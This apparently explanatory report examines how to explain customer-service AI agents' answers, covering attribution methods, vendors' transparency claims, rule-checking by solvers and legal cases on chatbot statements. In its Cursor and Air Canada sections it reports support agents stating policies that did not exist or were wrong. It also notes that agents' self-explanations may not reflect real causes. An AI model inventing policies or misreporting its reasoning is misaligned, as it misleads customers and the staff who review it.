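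The influence of training data is easier to test when the company has trained an existing model further on its own material. If the shop had trained the model further on 2,000 old support conversations, it could repeat only that training without the conversations about late returns and see whether the agent refuses less often.

### Building attribution into the model

Guide Labs takes a different approach with Steerling-8B, the model trained to fill in hidden tokens. In the report on it, from August 2026, Madsen and colleagues argue that most explanation methods fail because nothing in ordinary training makes a model suitable for them. They call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions:

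- *Agreement:* the scores predict what happens when someone changes the input or the model's internal values, within a stated tolerance.
- *Validity:* training has prepared the model for the kind of change used in the test.

If a score implies that hiding the return limit will lower the model's score for "30" by 2 points, and the measured drop is 1.9, the two agree within a tolerance of 0.2. The tolerance makes faithfulness a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg wanted. The second condition addresses the objection that a prompt with parts hidden is unusual input.

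One of Steerling-8B's three forms of attribution scores the words in the prompt. Software gradually changes the numbers representing each word from those of a hidden token to their actual values, and adds up how sensitive the output is to the change along the way. The start and end of this path occurred in training, but the mixtures in between are neither hidden tokens nor words, although Madsen and colleagues say that the states along the path are familiar from training. None of the four interpretability measures they track tests whether the word scores predict the effect of hiding a word.

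For concepts, the developers changed the model itself. A separate program labelled 11 billion passages of training text with about 33,000 concepts, and the model learned to predict these labels. It also has about three times as many unlabelled concepts, which it formed in training. Just before choosing a token, it splits its internal state into labelled concepts, unlabelled concepts and a remainder. The score of every possible token is the exact sum of the three contributions:

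score of "30" = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

This sum shows what the concepts contributed, but not what activated them. If a concept for return policies raises the score of "30", the article, the customer's message or both might have activated it. The layers before this step work much like those of any other model, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole network.

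The names of the concepts are another possible weakness. People rated how well each name fitted a set of typical words, without knowing whether software or a person had written it. The software's names scored 3.98 out of 5, and names written by people scored 3.50. Even a name that fits well can be incomplete. In the paper's example, a concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender. The calculated contribution would then be right, but the label would hide part of what affected the answer.

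The third form searches the training text for passages similar to the answer. It compares meaning instead of exact words, so it could find the page about "thirty days" that OLMoTrace would miss. The developers describe the results as "similarity, not causation", but they also call the search a scalable proxy for influence and don't test how well it approximates influence. In a check of the search software, a passage used as the query appeared among its own top ten results 96.8% of the time, which shows only that the index works.

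### What Steerling achieves and what it costs

After Steerling-8B was trained to follow instructions, labelled and unlabelled concepts together made up 89.3% of the total size of the contributions to its token scores. Because that figure includes unlabelled concepts, it is a poor guide to how much a person could read. If labelled concepts contribute 2.0 points to a token's score, unlabelled ones 2.5 and the remainder 0.5, the measure is 90%, but the labelled concepts supply only 40%. The developers could have raised the measure to 100% by removing the remainder, but they kept it because the model's abilities suffered too much without it. The measured overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts also rose from 1.5 to 2.9 (lower is better) during this last stage of training.

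The model has 8 billion parameters, and its main training run took about 21 days on 320 graphics processors. Before instruction training, it averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 57.8% for six open models of similar size. The gap is wider after instruction training, which most service agents need. The instruction-trained version averaged 33.6% on a partly different set of six benchmarks, compared with 45.4% for five other models. It was also trained on a version of the instruction data that excluded tool use, so a shop would have to teach it to look up orders.

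At least part of this gap comes from the far greater computing power used to train the other models, rather than from interpretability. To isolate the effect of interpretability, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concepts, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They conclude that the concepts reduce performance only slightly and that the reduction doesn't grow with scale. The concepts make up about 89% of the parameters in a tiny model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. But there is no version of Steerling-8B without them, so nobody has measured their effect on performance directly at that size.

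### Who can use these methods

Many companies reach their supplier's model through an application programming interface (API), a connection that accepts text and returns a reply. They receive neither the model's weights nor its training text, which rules out most of these methods:

| Method | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Attribution graph | Weights, and a network of features trained for that model |
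| Jacobian lens | Access to the model's internal numbers |
| OLMoTrace | The training text |
| Influence functions | Weights and the training examples |
| Steerling's concepts and word scores | Using Steerling as the agent's model |
| Steerling's search for similar text | The above and an index of the training text, about 808 gigabytes |

A shop that runs an open model has more options. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, free software that makes attribution graphs for several popular open models. The software needs a network of features already trained for the model in question, and training a new one is costly. Neuronpedia hosts the graphs online and presents replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. *J-Space*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example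 of the Jacobian lens on an open model.

A supplier could run such an analysis on its own model, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.5 Haiku, but one of its customers would have to persuade it to do so for a single disputed refusal.

A shop can measure the model's default answer through an API. Staff remove every return limit from the context, ask 100 times how long customers have to return headphones, and count the answers. If the model answers "30 days" 80 times, it tends to produce that number without any document. This doesn't show where the number in the disputed reply came from, but it shows what customers are likely to hear when the search fails to find the returns article.

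## What transparency do vendors claim, and what do they deliver?

Most shops buy their agent from a vendor, and when a customer complains, staff open the explanation screen that came with it. Few will measure the agent's default answers or delete articles from its context. Vendors make strong claims for these screens. In November 2025, Salesforce announced monitoring tools for Agentforce, its platform for service agents, and described them as "revealing exactly how agents make decisions". A month later, *Trace View* (Chen, 2025) presented a tool from the vendor Decagon for teams that want to "trace the exact logic" behind a response.

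Other vendors make similar claims on undated product pages, such as Sierra's *Agent Traces*, Zowie's *Traces* and Intercom's *Fin explained*. A Zendesk help page for a mid-2026 release describes how staff can look up the background to a single message. Smaller firms, including Airgentic and the Dutch company Unless, use the same language.

A transparency feature can provide a record of what happened, a source that supports the answer, evidence of what caused the answer, or a finding that the answer complies with a rule. The table shows each claim next to the material listed on the vendor's own pages.

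| Vendor and date | Claim | Material listed | What the material is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce, November 2025 | "revealing exactly how agents make decisions" | User inputs, replies, reasoning steps, model calls, guardrail checks | Record, including self-explanations |
| Zendesk, mid-2026 | "why the message was generated" | Procedure step, active instructions, the agent's written plan, the draft before tone settings | Record, including self-explanations |
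| Intercom, undated | Sources and settings that "shaped the response" | Sources, guidance, tone of voice | Record, with possible supporting sources |
| Sierra, undated | Traces "answer why" | Instructions, tool calls, knowledge lookups, network requests, timing | Record |
| Chen for Decagon, December 2025 | "trace the exact logic" | Steps, instructions, model responses, repeatable tests of a single turn | Record, plus a way to test causes |
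| Zowie, undated | "Every AI decision, explained" | Model calls, retrieved policies, tool responses, conditions and branches of coded rules | Record, and a cause where code decides |
| Unless, June 2026 | "see exactly which Source was used" | Customer message, memory, retrieved sources, model, output | Record, with possible supporting sources |
| Airgentic, undated | "knowing why those answers were given" | Reworded question, search results, text sent to the model, selected sources, reply | Record, with possible supporting sources |

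Nearly all of this material is a record of what happened. A shop is far better off with a good record than without one, but vendors claim to show why the agent gave an answer, and only coded rules and repeated tests can establish that.

### Wording that turns a record into a cause

Salesforce's undated guide *Agent Observability* makes the boldest claim of this kind, that observability "exposes the cognitive process". It then lists tool calls, retrieved context, reflection steps and decision branches, but not the calculation that turned the context into a refusal. Tool calls and retrieved context are events in the software around the model, and a log can record them reliably. Reflection steps are text that the model wrote about its own task, so they have all the weaknesses of a chain of thought. Decision branches may be branches of a preset workflow, in which case the log shows which branch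 the software took.

The guide also says that without a record of the model's reasoning, developers can't tell whether a response was "logically sound or simply confident". But reasoning text can also sound confident and be wrong. VentureBeat took the metaphor further in the title *Salesforce Agentforce Observability lets you watch your AI agents think*, but the article describes the same logs of inputs, replies, reasoning steps, model calls and guardrail checks.

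Vendors can describe a product like this without overstatement. For example, OpenAI's *Tracing* says that its dashboard shows "what your agent did", with the inputs, outputs, duration and status of each step.

Intercom describes Fin's sources inconsistently. Hone's *Debug Fin AI Agent answers* explains that staff can click on an answer to see the top items from the content library that Fin "found relevant" to the question. The heading above this list calls them sources "used by Fin AI Agent", and *Fin explained* says that sources "shaped the response". That last phrase is a causal claim, which doesn't follow from the search having found a source relevant. For the headphones, several articles could appear on the screen even if the model had taken the 30-day limit from the system prompt. Intercom may have a way of telling which passages the model relied on, but the help page doesn't describe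 one.

In March 2026, Fin (2026) extended the feature to phone calls. The announcement says users can see every source, rule and instruction that Fin "applied", and it calls this reviewing "Fin's reasoning". *See which knowledge sources your AI Agent uses*, an update from the messaging company respond.io, similarly refers first to sources that the agent "used" and then to sources that "influenced" its replies. The respond.io feature covers only test replies, so it can't help with a customer's complaint.

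In Zowie's own demonstration, a source gets credit for information it doesn't contain. A bank customer asks about her latest transfer to a man named Joe Brooks. The agent retrieves the bank's Transaction Disclosure Policy, checks the customer's identity, calls the banking system and reports a transfer of £250. Zowie then names the policy as "the exact source that informed" the response. A disclosure policy can't contain the amount of anyone's transfer, so a reviewer who clicked on the named source to check the figure wouldn't find it. The £250 came from the banking system, as another entry in the same trace shows. At most, the policy is why the agent was allowed to disclose the amount.

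Sierra lists four questions that its traces are meant to answer: why the agent chose a tool, what other options it had, whether conflicting instructions led it to a wrong decision, and whether the orchestration was flawed. A reader can find all the agent's options in a record of the available tools. For conflicting instructions, the trace can show that the context contained both "deny late returns" and "do everything to keep the customer happy". To find out whether the conflict changed the decision, someone has to remove one of the instructions and run the agent again.

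### What the logs can explain

A log alone can answer some "why" questions. *Agent Platform Tracing* (Scott, 2026) describes a Salesforce feature that stores each step of an action with its duration and status. In one example, an action ends in an error although the workflow inside it reports success. The log shows that the workflow searched the database for an account and found none. According to Scott, the action failed because it needed a result. Ordinary software produced this error, so a developer can confirm the explanation by reading the code.

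In another example, someone asks an assistant in the chat program Slack why a conversation took 4 seconds. The assistant replies that it actually took 2.69 seconds and that the slowest model call accounted for 38% of that. It can calculate both figures by adding and dividing the stored durations. The same assistant would have to guess how much the 30-day rule contributed to a refusal, because the log doesn't record that.

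Explaining a disputed answer depends heavily on storage details that product pages rarely mention. The feature Scott describes starts recording only after someone switches it on, so it can't recover earlier conversations. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* documents a convenient way to extract a whole conversation, including the model calls and actions, but only if the conversation began within the previous 72 hours. The records may remain in Salesforce's database for longer. A shop whose customers complain after a week would have to fetch them from there or routinely export every conversation.

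The headphones refusal depends on a delivery date. The order lookup succeeded and returned a date, but it is unclear whether that was the date of delivery or of dispatch. In January 2026, Zendesk (2026) announced that its logs would show the calls an agent makes to other systems, with full responses for calls that failed. For this lookup, staff would see the values that the agent stored from the response, but perhaps not the rest of it. Zendesk's later help page mentions the response in general terms, but its detailed list includes only the parameters and any error.

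The vendor Unless says its logs help when a customer asks why the agent said something specific. The logs include the "prompt structure", which may or may not mean the exact instructions the model received. A companion page, *Accountability*, says the records let a company "prove what the agent did and why". It also says that Unless keeps security-relevant logs for one year as standard and protects them against tampering. Both properties are valuable for proving what the agent did.

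Airgentic's list comes closest to a complete trace. It includes the reworded question the software searched with, the search results it considered, and the payloads (the data it sent to the language model). With those, a shop could see whether the rewording had dropped the mention of the crackling earpiece, and could attempt a replay. Salesforce also lists "gateway inputs and outputs" among its stored fields, which presumably means the text sent to the model and the text it returned.

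Zendesk's logs include a field called "Response before customization", which holds the text that the agent generated before the software applied its persona and the company's instructions. Staff can compare this draft with the final message to see whether customisation changed the answer. If the draft offered the customer a choice between a refund and store credit and the final message mentions only store credit, the change happened during customisation. The comparison doesn't show which instruction was responsible, but it rules out every cause that acts only on the draft. The logs also list "active instructions", but this list shows only which instructions were switched on.

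### Explanations that another model writes

Several of these products also give explanations in words. Zendesk shows the agent's "Plan", which it describes as the agent's reasoning about how to resolve the issue, and an AI-generated explanation of why the software assigned a message to a particular category. Gorgias' *AI Agent Reasoning* promises staff a view of "exactly how AI Agent thinks", in a panel that shows the agent's goal, the knowledge it used and why it closed the conversation or handed it over. Cohen's *Tracing and debugging your AOPs* describes Decagon's Trace View as showing the path through a conversation along with "the agent's own rationale for each step".

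These are all self-explanations or close to it. They can help staff guess what went wrong, but staff can't tell from the screen whether an explanation is true or only plausible.

A second group of tools uses a separate assistant to interpret the log for staff. In My AskAI's *How to debug an AI answer*, staff select a conversation and ask an assistant called Echo, which "will then explain why the answer was given". Decagon's Duet analyses the logs and suggests a root cause. Such an assistant can save hours of reading, and it can report facts from the log that were not in the original agent's input, such as an error in a search. However, its explanation is still an interpretation of the log. Cohen recommends using Duet once staff have a few theories about the problem, which is sensible because they can then test the theory it favours.

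Decagon's glossary entry *Explainable AI* warns that explanations "can themselves be misleading" if the method behind them does not reflect how the model behaves, and says that they need ongoing validation. Most product pages omit this warning.

Decagon also comes closest to offering that validation. According to Chen, staff can turn a real conversation into a test case, replay one turn with changed instructions, and run it several times, because the underlying models don't always give the same answer. Decagon sells this as a way to confirm that a fix works, but it would work equally well for finding out what caused an answer. In the headphones example, staff could replay the refusal 20 times with the 30-day limit and 20 times with a 60-day limit.

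The design of Decagon's agents may make such tests easier to interpret. Companies write procedures divided into steps, and the agent receives instructions for one step at a time instead of a single long prompt. With less text in the context, there are fewer hidden copies of the same rule. But Cohen notes that the agent decides which procedure to load and when to switch, so the choice of procedure may need an explanation too.

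On its product page, Sierra describes *Insights* as a way to understand "the reasoning behind every agent action or answer." The feature lets users view knowledge sources, systems accessed and more. Elsewhere on the page, Sierra offers experiments with different hand-off rules and degrees of determinism as a way to improve customer engagement. If the software assigned customers to the variants at random, such an experiment would show a rule's average effect on outcomes, which a list of sources cannot show.

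### When the rule is a piece of code

Zowie also promises "deterministic audit trails", which is the best supported of these claims. Its agent includes a Decision Engine, which runs rules as ordinary program code. In the bank example, the program compares the last four digits of the customer's card with "4821" and takes one branch if they match. The log records the condition, the values and the branch taken.

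A shop could handle returns the same way. The program would contain a line such as "if days since delivery > 30, refuse", and the log for the headphones would read "35 > 30, refuse". As with a scripted bot, staff could find the cause of the decision in this entry without any reruns. If the code reads the limit from one stored setting, the copies of the rule in the returns article and the system prompt didn't affect the decision, even if the reply cites the article.

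"Deterministic" means that the same values always lead to the same result, whether or not the values are right. Suppose a customer writes that her headphones arrived "about five weeks ago", and the software uses a model to convert her message into a number of days. The model fills in 35, but she was rounding, and the parcel actually arrived 29 days ago. The program then wrongly refuses the return, and the log accurately records the comparison that led to the refusal.

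| Step in the headphones case | Carried out by | What the log establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the message as an ordinary return and not a fault report | Model | Which category the model chose |
| Turn "about five weeks ago" into 35 | Model | Which number the model produced |
| Compare 35 with 30 | Code | Why the outcome was a refusal, given the 35 |
| Write the reply | Model | Which words the customer received |

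Zowie's demonstration also mixes model calls with code. A language model works out what the customer wants, code checks her identity, and another model call turns the raw data into a readable message. The company says Decision Engine processes log "program execution, not LLM interpretation", which is accurate for the coded step. Its headline, "Every AI decision, explained", extends that guarantee to the steps that a model carries out.

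Small error rates in the other steps add up. Suppose the model puts the message in the right category in 97% of conversations, extracts the right number in 95% and words the result correctly in 99%. If these errors are independent, all three steps succeed in 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 91%, of conversations. In the remaining 9%, something goes wrong although the rule itself never fails. (These rates are invented.)

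Much of this is avoidable. The program can take the delivery date from the order system, and the shop can send a prepared text for refusals. Each change moves a step from the model to code, so more of the trace can be understood without further explanation. Where a model still has to supply a value, the log should store the sentence it took the value from. Staff could then see "about five weeks ago" next to the 35 and ask the customer for the date.

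Some rules are hard to handle this way. For the customer who spent a week in hospital, the program would need a value for "special circumstances", and a model or a member of staff would have to supply it. The log might then read "special circumstances = false, refuse". That correctly explains what caused the refusal, but the customer is disputing the "false", and the code doesn't show where that value came from.

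### Checking an answer against the rules

Code can also check an answer after a model has written it. Amazon sells a service that does this, called Automated Reasoning checks. A company supplies its policy, and software translates it into logical rules that staff can review. When the agent answers a question, a language model translates the exchange into statements that use the same terms as the rules. A solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of statements, then tests the answer against the rules.

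A simplified returns policy might contain two rules:

- If the item is not faulty and more than 30 days have passed, there is no refund.
- If the item is faulty, there is a refund.

The agent's answer translates to "35 days, not faulty, no refund". To test the refusal, the solver assumes that the customer gets a refund. This assumption contradicts the first rule, so the refusal follows from the policy. If the agent had granted the refund, the same contradiction would show that the answer broke the policy.

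An answer can also neither follow from the policy nor contradict it. If the customer mentions a crackle but nobody has established whether the headphones are faulty, the rules allow both a refund and a refusal. The solver can then report that the policy doesn't settle the answer. This is often the most useful result because it shows which fact is missing, so the agent can ask about it before deciding.

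This type of check establishes compliance more rigorously than a model judging another model's answer can. It doesn't consider whether the limit came from the article, the system prompt or the model's general knowledge. A company that reports "our answers are mathematically verified" is therefore making a claim only about compliance, and that claim may be sound.

The translation is the weak point, because the solver's logic is exact but works on statements that a language model prepared. If that model converts "about five weeks" to 35 days, the solver will confirm a refusal based on the wrong number. Someone may also have mistranslated the policy, for example by leaving out an exception for gifts, in which case the solver will approve refusals that staff would reverse.

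If the check rejects a draft, the check is part of what caused the final answer, as was the policy layer that blocked the tablet refund. The trace should then store the rejected draft and the rule it broke.

### Zendesk's 87%

Vendors often cite surveys to support their transparency features. A Zendesk opinion article in Verdict, a business news site, states that 87% of customer-experience leaders agree that transparency will be non-negotiable for any customer-facing AI within two years. The figure comes from Zendesk's own research, but the company's global press release, *Contextual Intelligence Becomes the New Standard for Exceptional Customer Experience in 2026* (2025), reports 80%. The 87% appears in *Contextual Intelligence Becomes New Standard for Exceptional CX*, an edition of the release that mostly reports British results, so it is apparently the UK figure.

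Zendesk surveyed roughly 190 British leaders, judging by its full report. Of the 5,115 business respondents, 5% were in the UK, and about three quarters of all business respondents were leaders rather than front-line staff. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about five percentage points in either direction. Whether or not the difference from the global figure is real, quoting the higher number without naming the country is misleading.

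Other figures from the survey also differ between the report and the press release. The share of "high-maturity" organisations that have or plan controls on AI reasoning is 86% in the report and 98% in the press release. Zendesk assigns organisations to this group partly by how deeply they have adopted AI and what return they have seen from it. Such organisations would very likely have more AI controls than the rest, so the comparison is weak evidence that the controls bring success.

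The report also states that only 37% of organisations currently give staff or customers the rationale behind an AI decision. IT Brief New Zealand's coverage of the Asia-Pacific results quotes Zendesk's figure that 35% of organisations provide "a clear, auditable record of AI decisions". A rationale is different from a record, but respondents may have counted a link to a help article as either. The survey measures what managers want and say they have, so it can't show whether the explanations are true.

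Zendesk's report illustrates a good explanation with an invented customer who asks why she was denied a refund. The agent replies that she is trying to return an item "outside of our 30-day window", and she answers, "Got it, thanks for letting me know." This is much better than the report's bad example, in which the agent says only that "our system" made the decision. If coded rules decided the return, the reply also gives the cause of the refusal. If a language model decided it, the reply gives a rule that would justify the refusal, but the customer's satisfaction is no evidence that the model refused for that reason.

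The Verdict article also treats the model's "chain of thought" and the sources behind a response as a view of the decision process. It says that an explanation should be "accurate, consistent, and understandable". Those are good standards, but neither the chain of thought nor the sources can be assumed to explain a response accurately without testing.

### What outsiders have found

There is little independent evidence about these claims. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) built *The AI Agent Index*, the first public database of deployed AI agents, from published information and correspondence with developers. They found that developers provide ample information about what their agents can do, but only limited information about safety and risk management. A successor, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), covers 30 widely used agents in six areas: legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy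 and control, interaction with other systems, evaluation, and safety.

Such an index lets a buyer compare what vendors disclose, but someone has to run the product to find out whether its "reasoning" panel shows the real cause of an answer.

Real Story Group, an analyst firm, is sceptical of the logs themselves. In *From Agentic Pilot to Production, Part 4*, it says that current tools serve developers, while the people who have to trust the results work in compliance, finance or operations. It calls this gap "quite wide", including for agents built into larger products such as Agentforce. It also argues that a "why trail" is incomplete if it records the tool calls but not the context the agent was operating in. This is the firm's opinion, not a test result, but it is consistent with the storage limits in the vendors' own documentation.

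A shop can run a small test before signing a contract. Staff choose an unusual return limit, such as 37 days, which the model is unlikely to produce from its training alone. In 20 test conversations, the limit appears only in the returns article. In another 20, it appears only in the system prompt, and the article describes how to return an item without giving a limit. Staff then check which source the vendor's screen shows for the "37 days" in each reply. If the screen shows the article in both sets, it is listing what the search found relevant, even if the product page describes it differently.

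Citations affect how much people trust an answer, even when they haven't read the sources. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. The researchers recorded how much participants said they trusted each answer and whether they checked the citations. Trust was significantly higher when citations were present, even when they were random.

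Trust was significantly lower when participants checked the citations. Checking may have lowered trust by revealing irrelevant links, but participants chose whether to check, and those who already distrusted an answer were probably more likely to do so. The finding about random citations is more solid because the researchers controlled which citations people saw. Participants asked general questions and had no refund at stake, so a customer who has just been refused a refund may well look more closely at the citations.

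Intercom's *Fin's email answers now include inline sources* (2025) announced links beside each passage of an email and said that this makes information faster to verify and "helps build trust in Fin's responses". Both claims are probably true. But if random links also raise trust, better satisfaction scores after such a change don't show that the links are accurate. A shop would have to check a sample of the links to find out.

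## What must a company explain when a customer disputes an answer?

If a customer takes a dispute to a court or regulator, the law determines what the company must show. In the best-known case about a customer-service chatbot, the company lost even though nobody had found out why the chatbot gave its answer.

### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot answered that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page where the airline stated that it doesn't consider such requests after the trip. Moffatt booked two flights at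 full price and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused the reduction.

Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page, but Rivers saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

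Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so we don't know whether a language model wrote the answer. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) treats the case as an example of a system that makes up something plausible when it lacks information, but nothing in the decision supports this. The conversation took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and an employee may have written the wrong rule into a scripted reply. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the words were "misleading" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. This reply would fit a prepared text at least as well as a generated one.

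The outcome did not depend on what caused the error. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. The cause could have mattered mainly for negligence, but Rivers did not ask how the error arose before finding that the airline had failed to take reasonable care. If the airline had proved that an outdated article caused the answer, it would also have proved that it had failed to update the article. Evidence of care, such as test results or regular reviews of conversations, would probably have helped the airline more.

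Records mattered much more in this case than the cause of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada relied on terms in its tariff, the document that contains its conditions of carriage, but submitted only a description of them. Rivers held that a company has to produce the contract if it wants to rely on it. Rivers was asking for a justification under the rules, and the headphones shop would also have to give one, by showing that the 30-day limit was part of the terms when the customer bought the headphones. The system prompt would be of little use for this, even if it caused the refusal, because the customer never saw it.

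Rivers also had to decide how much the bereavement fare would have been. Moffatt said an airline employee had put it at about $380 per flight. Air Canada provided no evidence of a different fare, so Rivers assumed its evidence would not have helped its case and accepted the $380. A company that can't produce its trace risks a similar assumption about what its agent wrote, especially if the customer has a screenshot, as Moffatt did.

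The airline had to pay $812.02, including interest and fees. A small-claims decision from one province does not bind other courts, so PYMNTS goes too far when it writes that the ruling "established" companies' liability for their AI systems' statements.

### Cursor's invented policy

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI-assisted program for writing code, noticed that it logged them out when they switched computers. When one of them contacted support, "Sam" replied with an email that, according to eWeek, described "one device per subscription" as a core security feature. Sam was a generative customer-service agent, and the policy it described did not exist. Fortune reported a wave of cancellations.

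Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell replied on Reddit that there was no such policy and that this was "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot", according to PYMNTS. His reply identifies the system that produced the answer and confirms that no rule supported it, but doesn't explain why the agent described a policy rather than, for example, a fault.

The invented device limit has several possible causes. The search may have found an article about the security of user accounts, and the model may have wrongly inferred a device limit from it. The model may have relied on its general knowledge of software licences, many of which do limit the number of devices. Or the user's message may have made the log-outs sound deliberate. Fortune called the answer a hallucination, which classifies the error but doesn't identify its cause. If Cursor kept the context, it could have rerun the model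 with the article removed or the message reworded, and counted how often the invented limit still appeared.

Truell's reply was enough for a customer who only wanted to know whether she could use two computers. The company needs to know the cause of a wrong answer when it has to find out who else received one. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation*, a legal commentary, argues that a wrong answer may oblige an organisation to investigate, determine whether other users were affected and repair the harm, even if the chatbot had no authority to change any terms.

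Suppose the shop's agent told a customer that she had 45 days to return her headphones, when the limit was 30. If an incorrect version of the returns article caused this, staff can search the traces for every conversation that contained that version. If the article was correct and the agent makes the mistake in 2 of 100 reruns, the cause is probably a general weakness of the agent. If 3,000 customers asked a similar question, staff should then expect about 60 wrong answers (these numbers are invented). Staff would have to search the agent's replies to find these errors, because the articles in those conversations were all correct.

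### Google's summaries in Munich

The most prominent ruling of 2026 concerns a search engine rather than a customer-service agent. On 9 June, the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. According to *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026), the summaries had linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps, although none of the cited sources did so. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements.

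Google argued that users could check its summaries by following the links. According to Android Authority's *Court actually holds Google responsible for everything AI Overviews get wrong* (2026), the court rejected this because each summary was a statement that readers could understand without the sources. Air Canada had made much the same argument about its linked page.

Comparing the summaries with their sources tests citation correctness and requires no evidence of how the model arrived at the claim. Android Authority suggests that Google might have escaped liability if it had merely shown results in which a third party made the accusation. Whether a source supports a statement can therefore matter legally, even when nobody knows whether the model used that source.

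TechCentral's *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (2026) reports that Google will challenge the ruling and that it describes the case as one of isolated errors. The ruling concerns businesses harmed by statements about them, so it can't be applied directly to a customer who relied on a statement made to her.

### What an ordinary answer requires in Europe

European law treats ordinary answers differently from decisions with serious consequences. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to both when a company processes personal data. Under Article 15, people can get a copy of the data a company holds about them. The headphones customer could ask for her conversation, the delivery date and any notes the agent had stored about her.

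In the hospital case, the customer could use this right to learn something that the agent's explanation left out. If the agent's memory contained a note that she had returned four items that year, she would learn that the shop held the note, because it is personal data, but not whether it had influenced the refusal. The right doesn't normally cover material that isn't about her, such as the shop's general instructions.

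The EU's AI Act also requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people to tell them they are dealing with a machine, unless this is already obvious (Article 50(1)). The law firm Cobalt notes that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026, despite other delays that year. An AI agent's email signed "Sam" with no further notice would be hard to reconcile with it. Such a notice gives the customer a reason to doubt the answer but doesn't explain why the agent gave it.

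### When an answer becomes a serious decision

Article 22 of the GDPR imposes stricter duties for decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An automatic refusal of health insurance would very likely count too. Article 22 does not cover telling a customer that the return limit is 30 days, because that is not a decision about her.

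A refused refund is harder to classify. Most people would not compare losing the price of some headphones to being denied credit, but a customer could argue that refusing money the contract entitles her to has a legal effect. The size of the sum may not be decisive, since the leading ruling on explanations, the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), arose from a mobile phone contract for €10 a month.

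Article 22 can also apply when another company or a member of staff is involved. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, the Court held in its earlier SCHUFA ruling that an automated credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it to make or end a contract. A shop whose agent refuses returns based on a vendor's fraud score would need to consider this ruling if the refusals are serious enough.

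### The procedure actually applied

For decisions covered by Article 22, the company must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". In the Austrian case, a phone company had refused a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and explained that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. According to the Austrian court, this information made her credit standing look very good, the opposite of the actual assessment.

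The explanation she received supported a different result, so it was not even plausible. The Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Reasons that merely could have justified the refusal would therefore not be enough. If the real assessment differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had described to her, the company also had to explain the difference.

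The Court didn't demand every technical detail. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the formula, the values assigned to CK and, so that she could check them, a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The judges held that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet the requirement. If a company simply handed over a vendor's full trace, that would fail for the same reason.

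The Court suggested instead that it could be enough to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Replays with altered inputs can provide this kind of causal explanation. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), isn't binding, but it goes slightly further than the judgment's wording and requires that people can understand how the company used their data, as well as which data it used.

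Unlike a fixed formula, a service agent can reach different results from the same data. Suppose the refusal in the hospital case is serious enough to fall under Article 22, and the agent refuses in 70 of 100 replays with the note about earlier returns and in 30 of 100 without it (invented numbers). By the same calculation as for the return limit, the chance that the note made the difference in the customer's case is between 57% and 100%. The shop can truthfully tell her that her earlier returns made a refusal more likely, but not that she would have received a refund without them.

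No ruling has yet settled whether such a statement satisfies the GDPR. The judgment does make clear that a system's complexity doesn't release a company from its duty to explain. The shop avoids the problem if coded rules make the decision, because it can calculate exactly how a different date or number of returns would have affected the decision.

A company can't refuse to explain an answer just because the explanation involves trade secrets, either. If it considers part of the explanation secret, perhaps because it would reveal a vendor's method, it has to give that part to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests. The ruling bars national laws, like Austria's, that deny access as a rule whenever a trade secret is involved.

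### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law has required lenders to explain credit refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons or tell them they can request them. Citing the lender's internal policies or saying the applicant's score was too low isn't enough, so a reply like "our policy doesn't allow this", which is common in customer service, would be inadequate.

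Like the European ruling, the official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender to give the real basis of its decision, by accurately describing the factors it "actually considered or scored". But the lender doesn't need to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" can be a sufficient reason.

The commentary also describes ways to select the main reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. One compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and another compares her with all applicants. Suppose a lender requires 60 points:

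| Factor (invented points) | Applicant | Average of people who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 18 | 20 | 28 |
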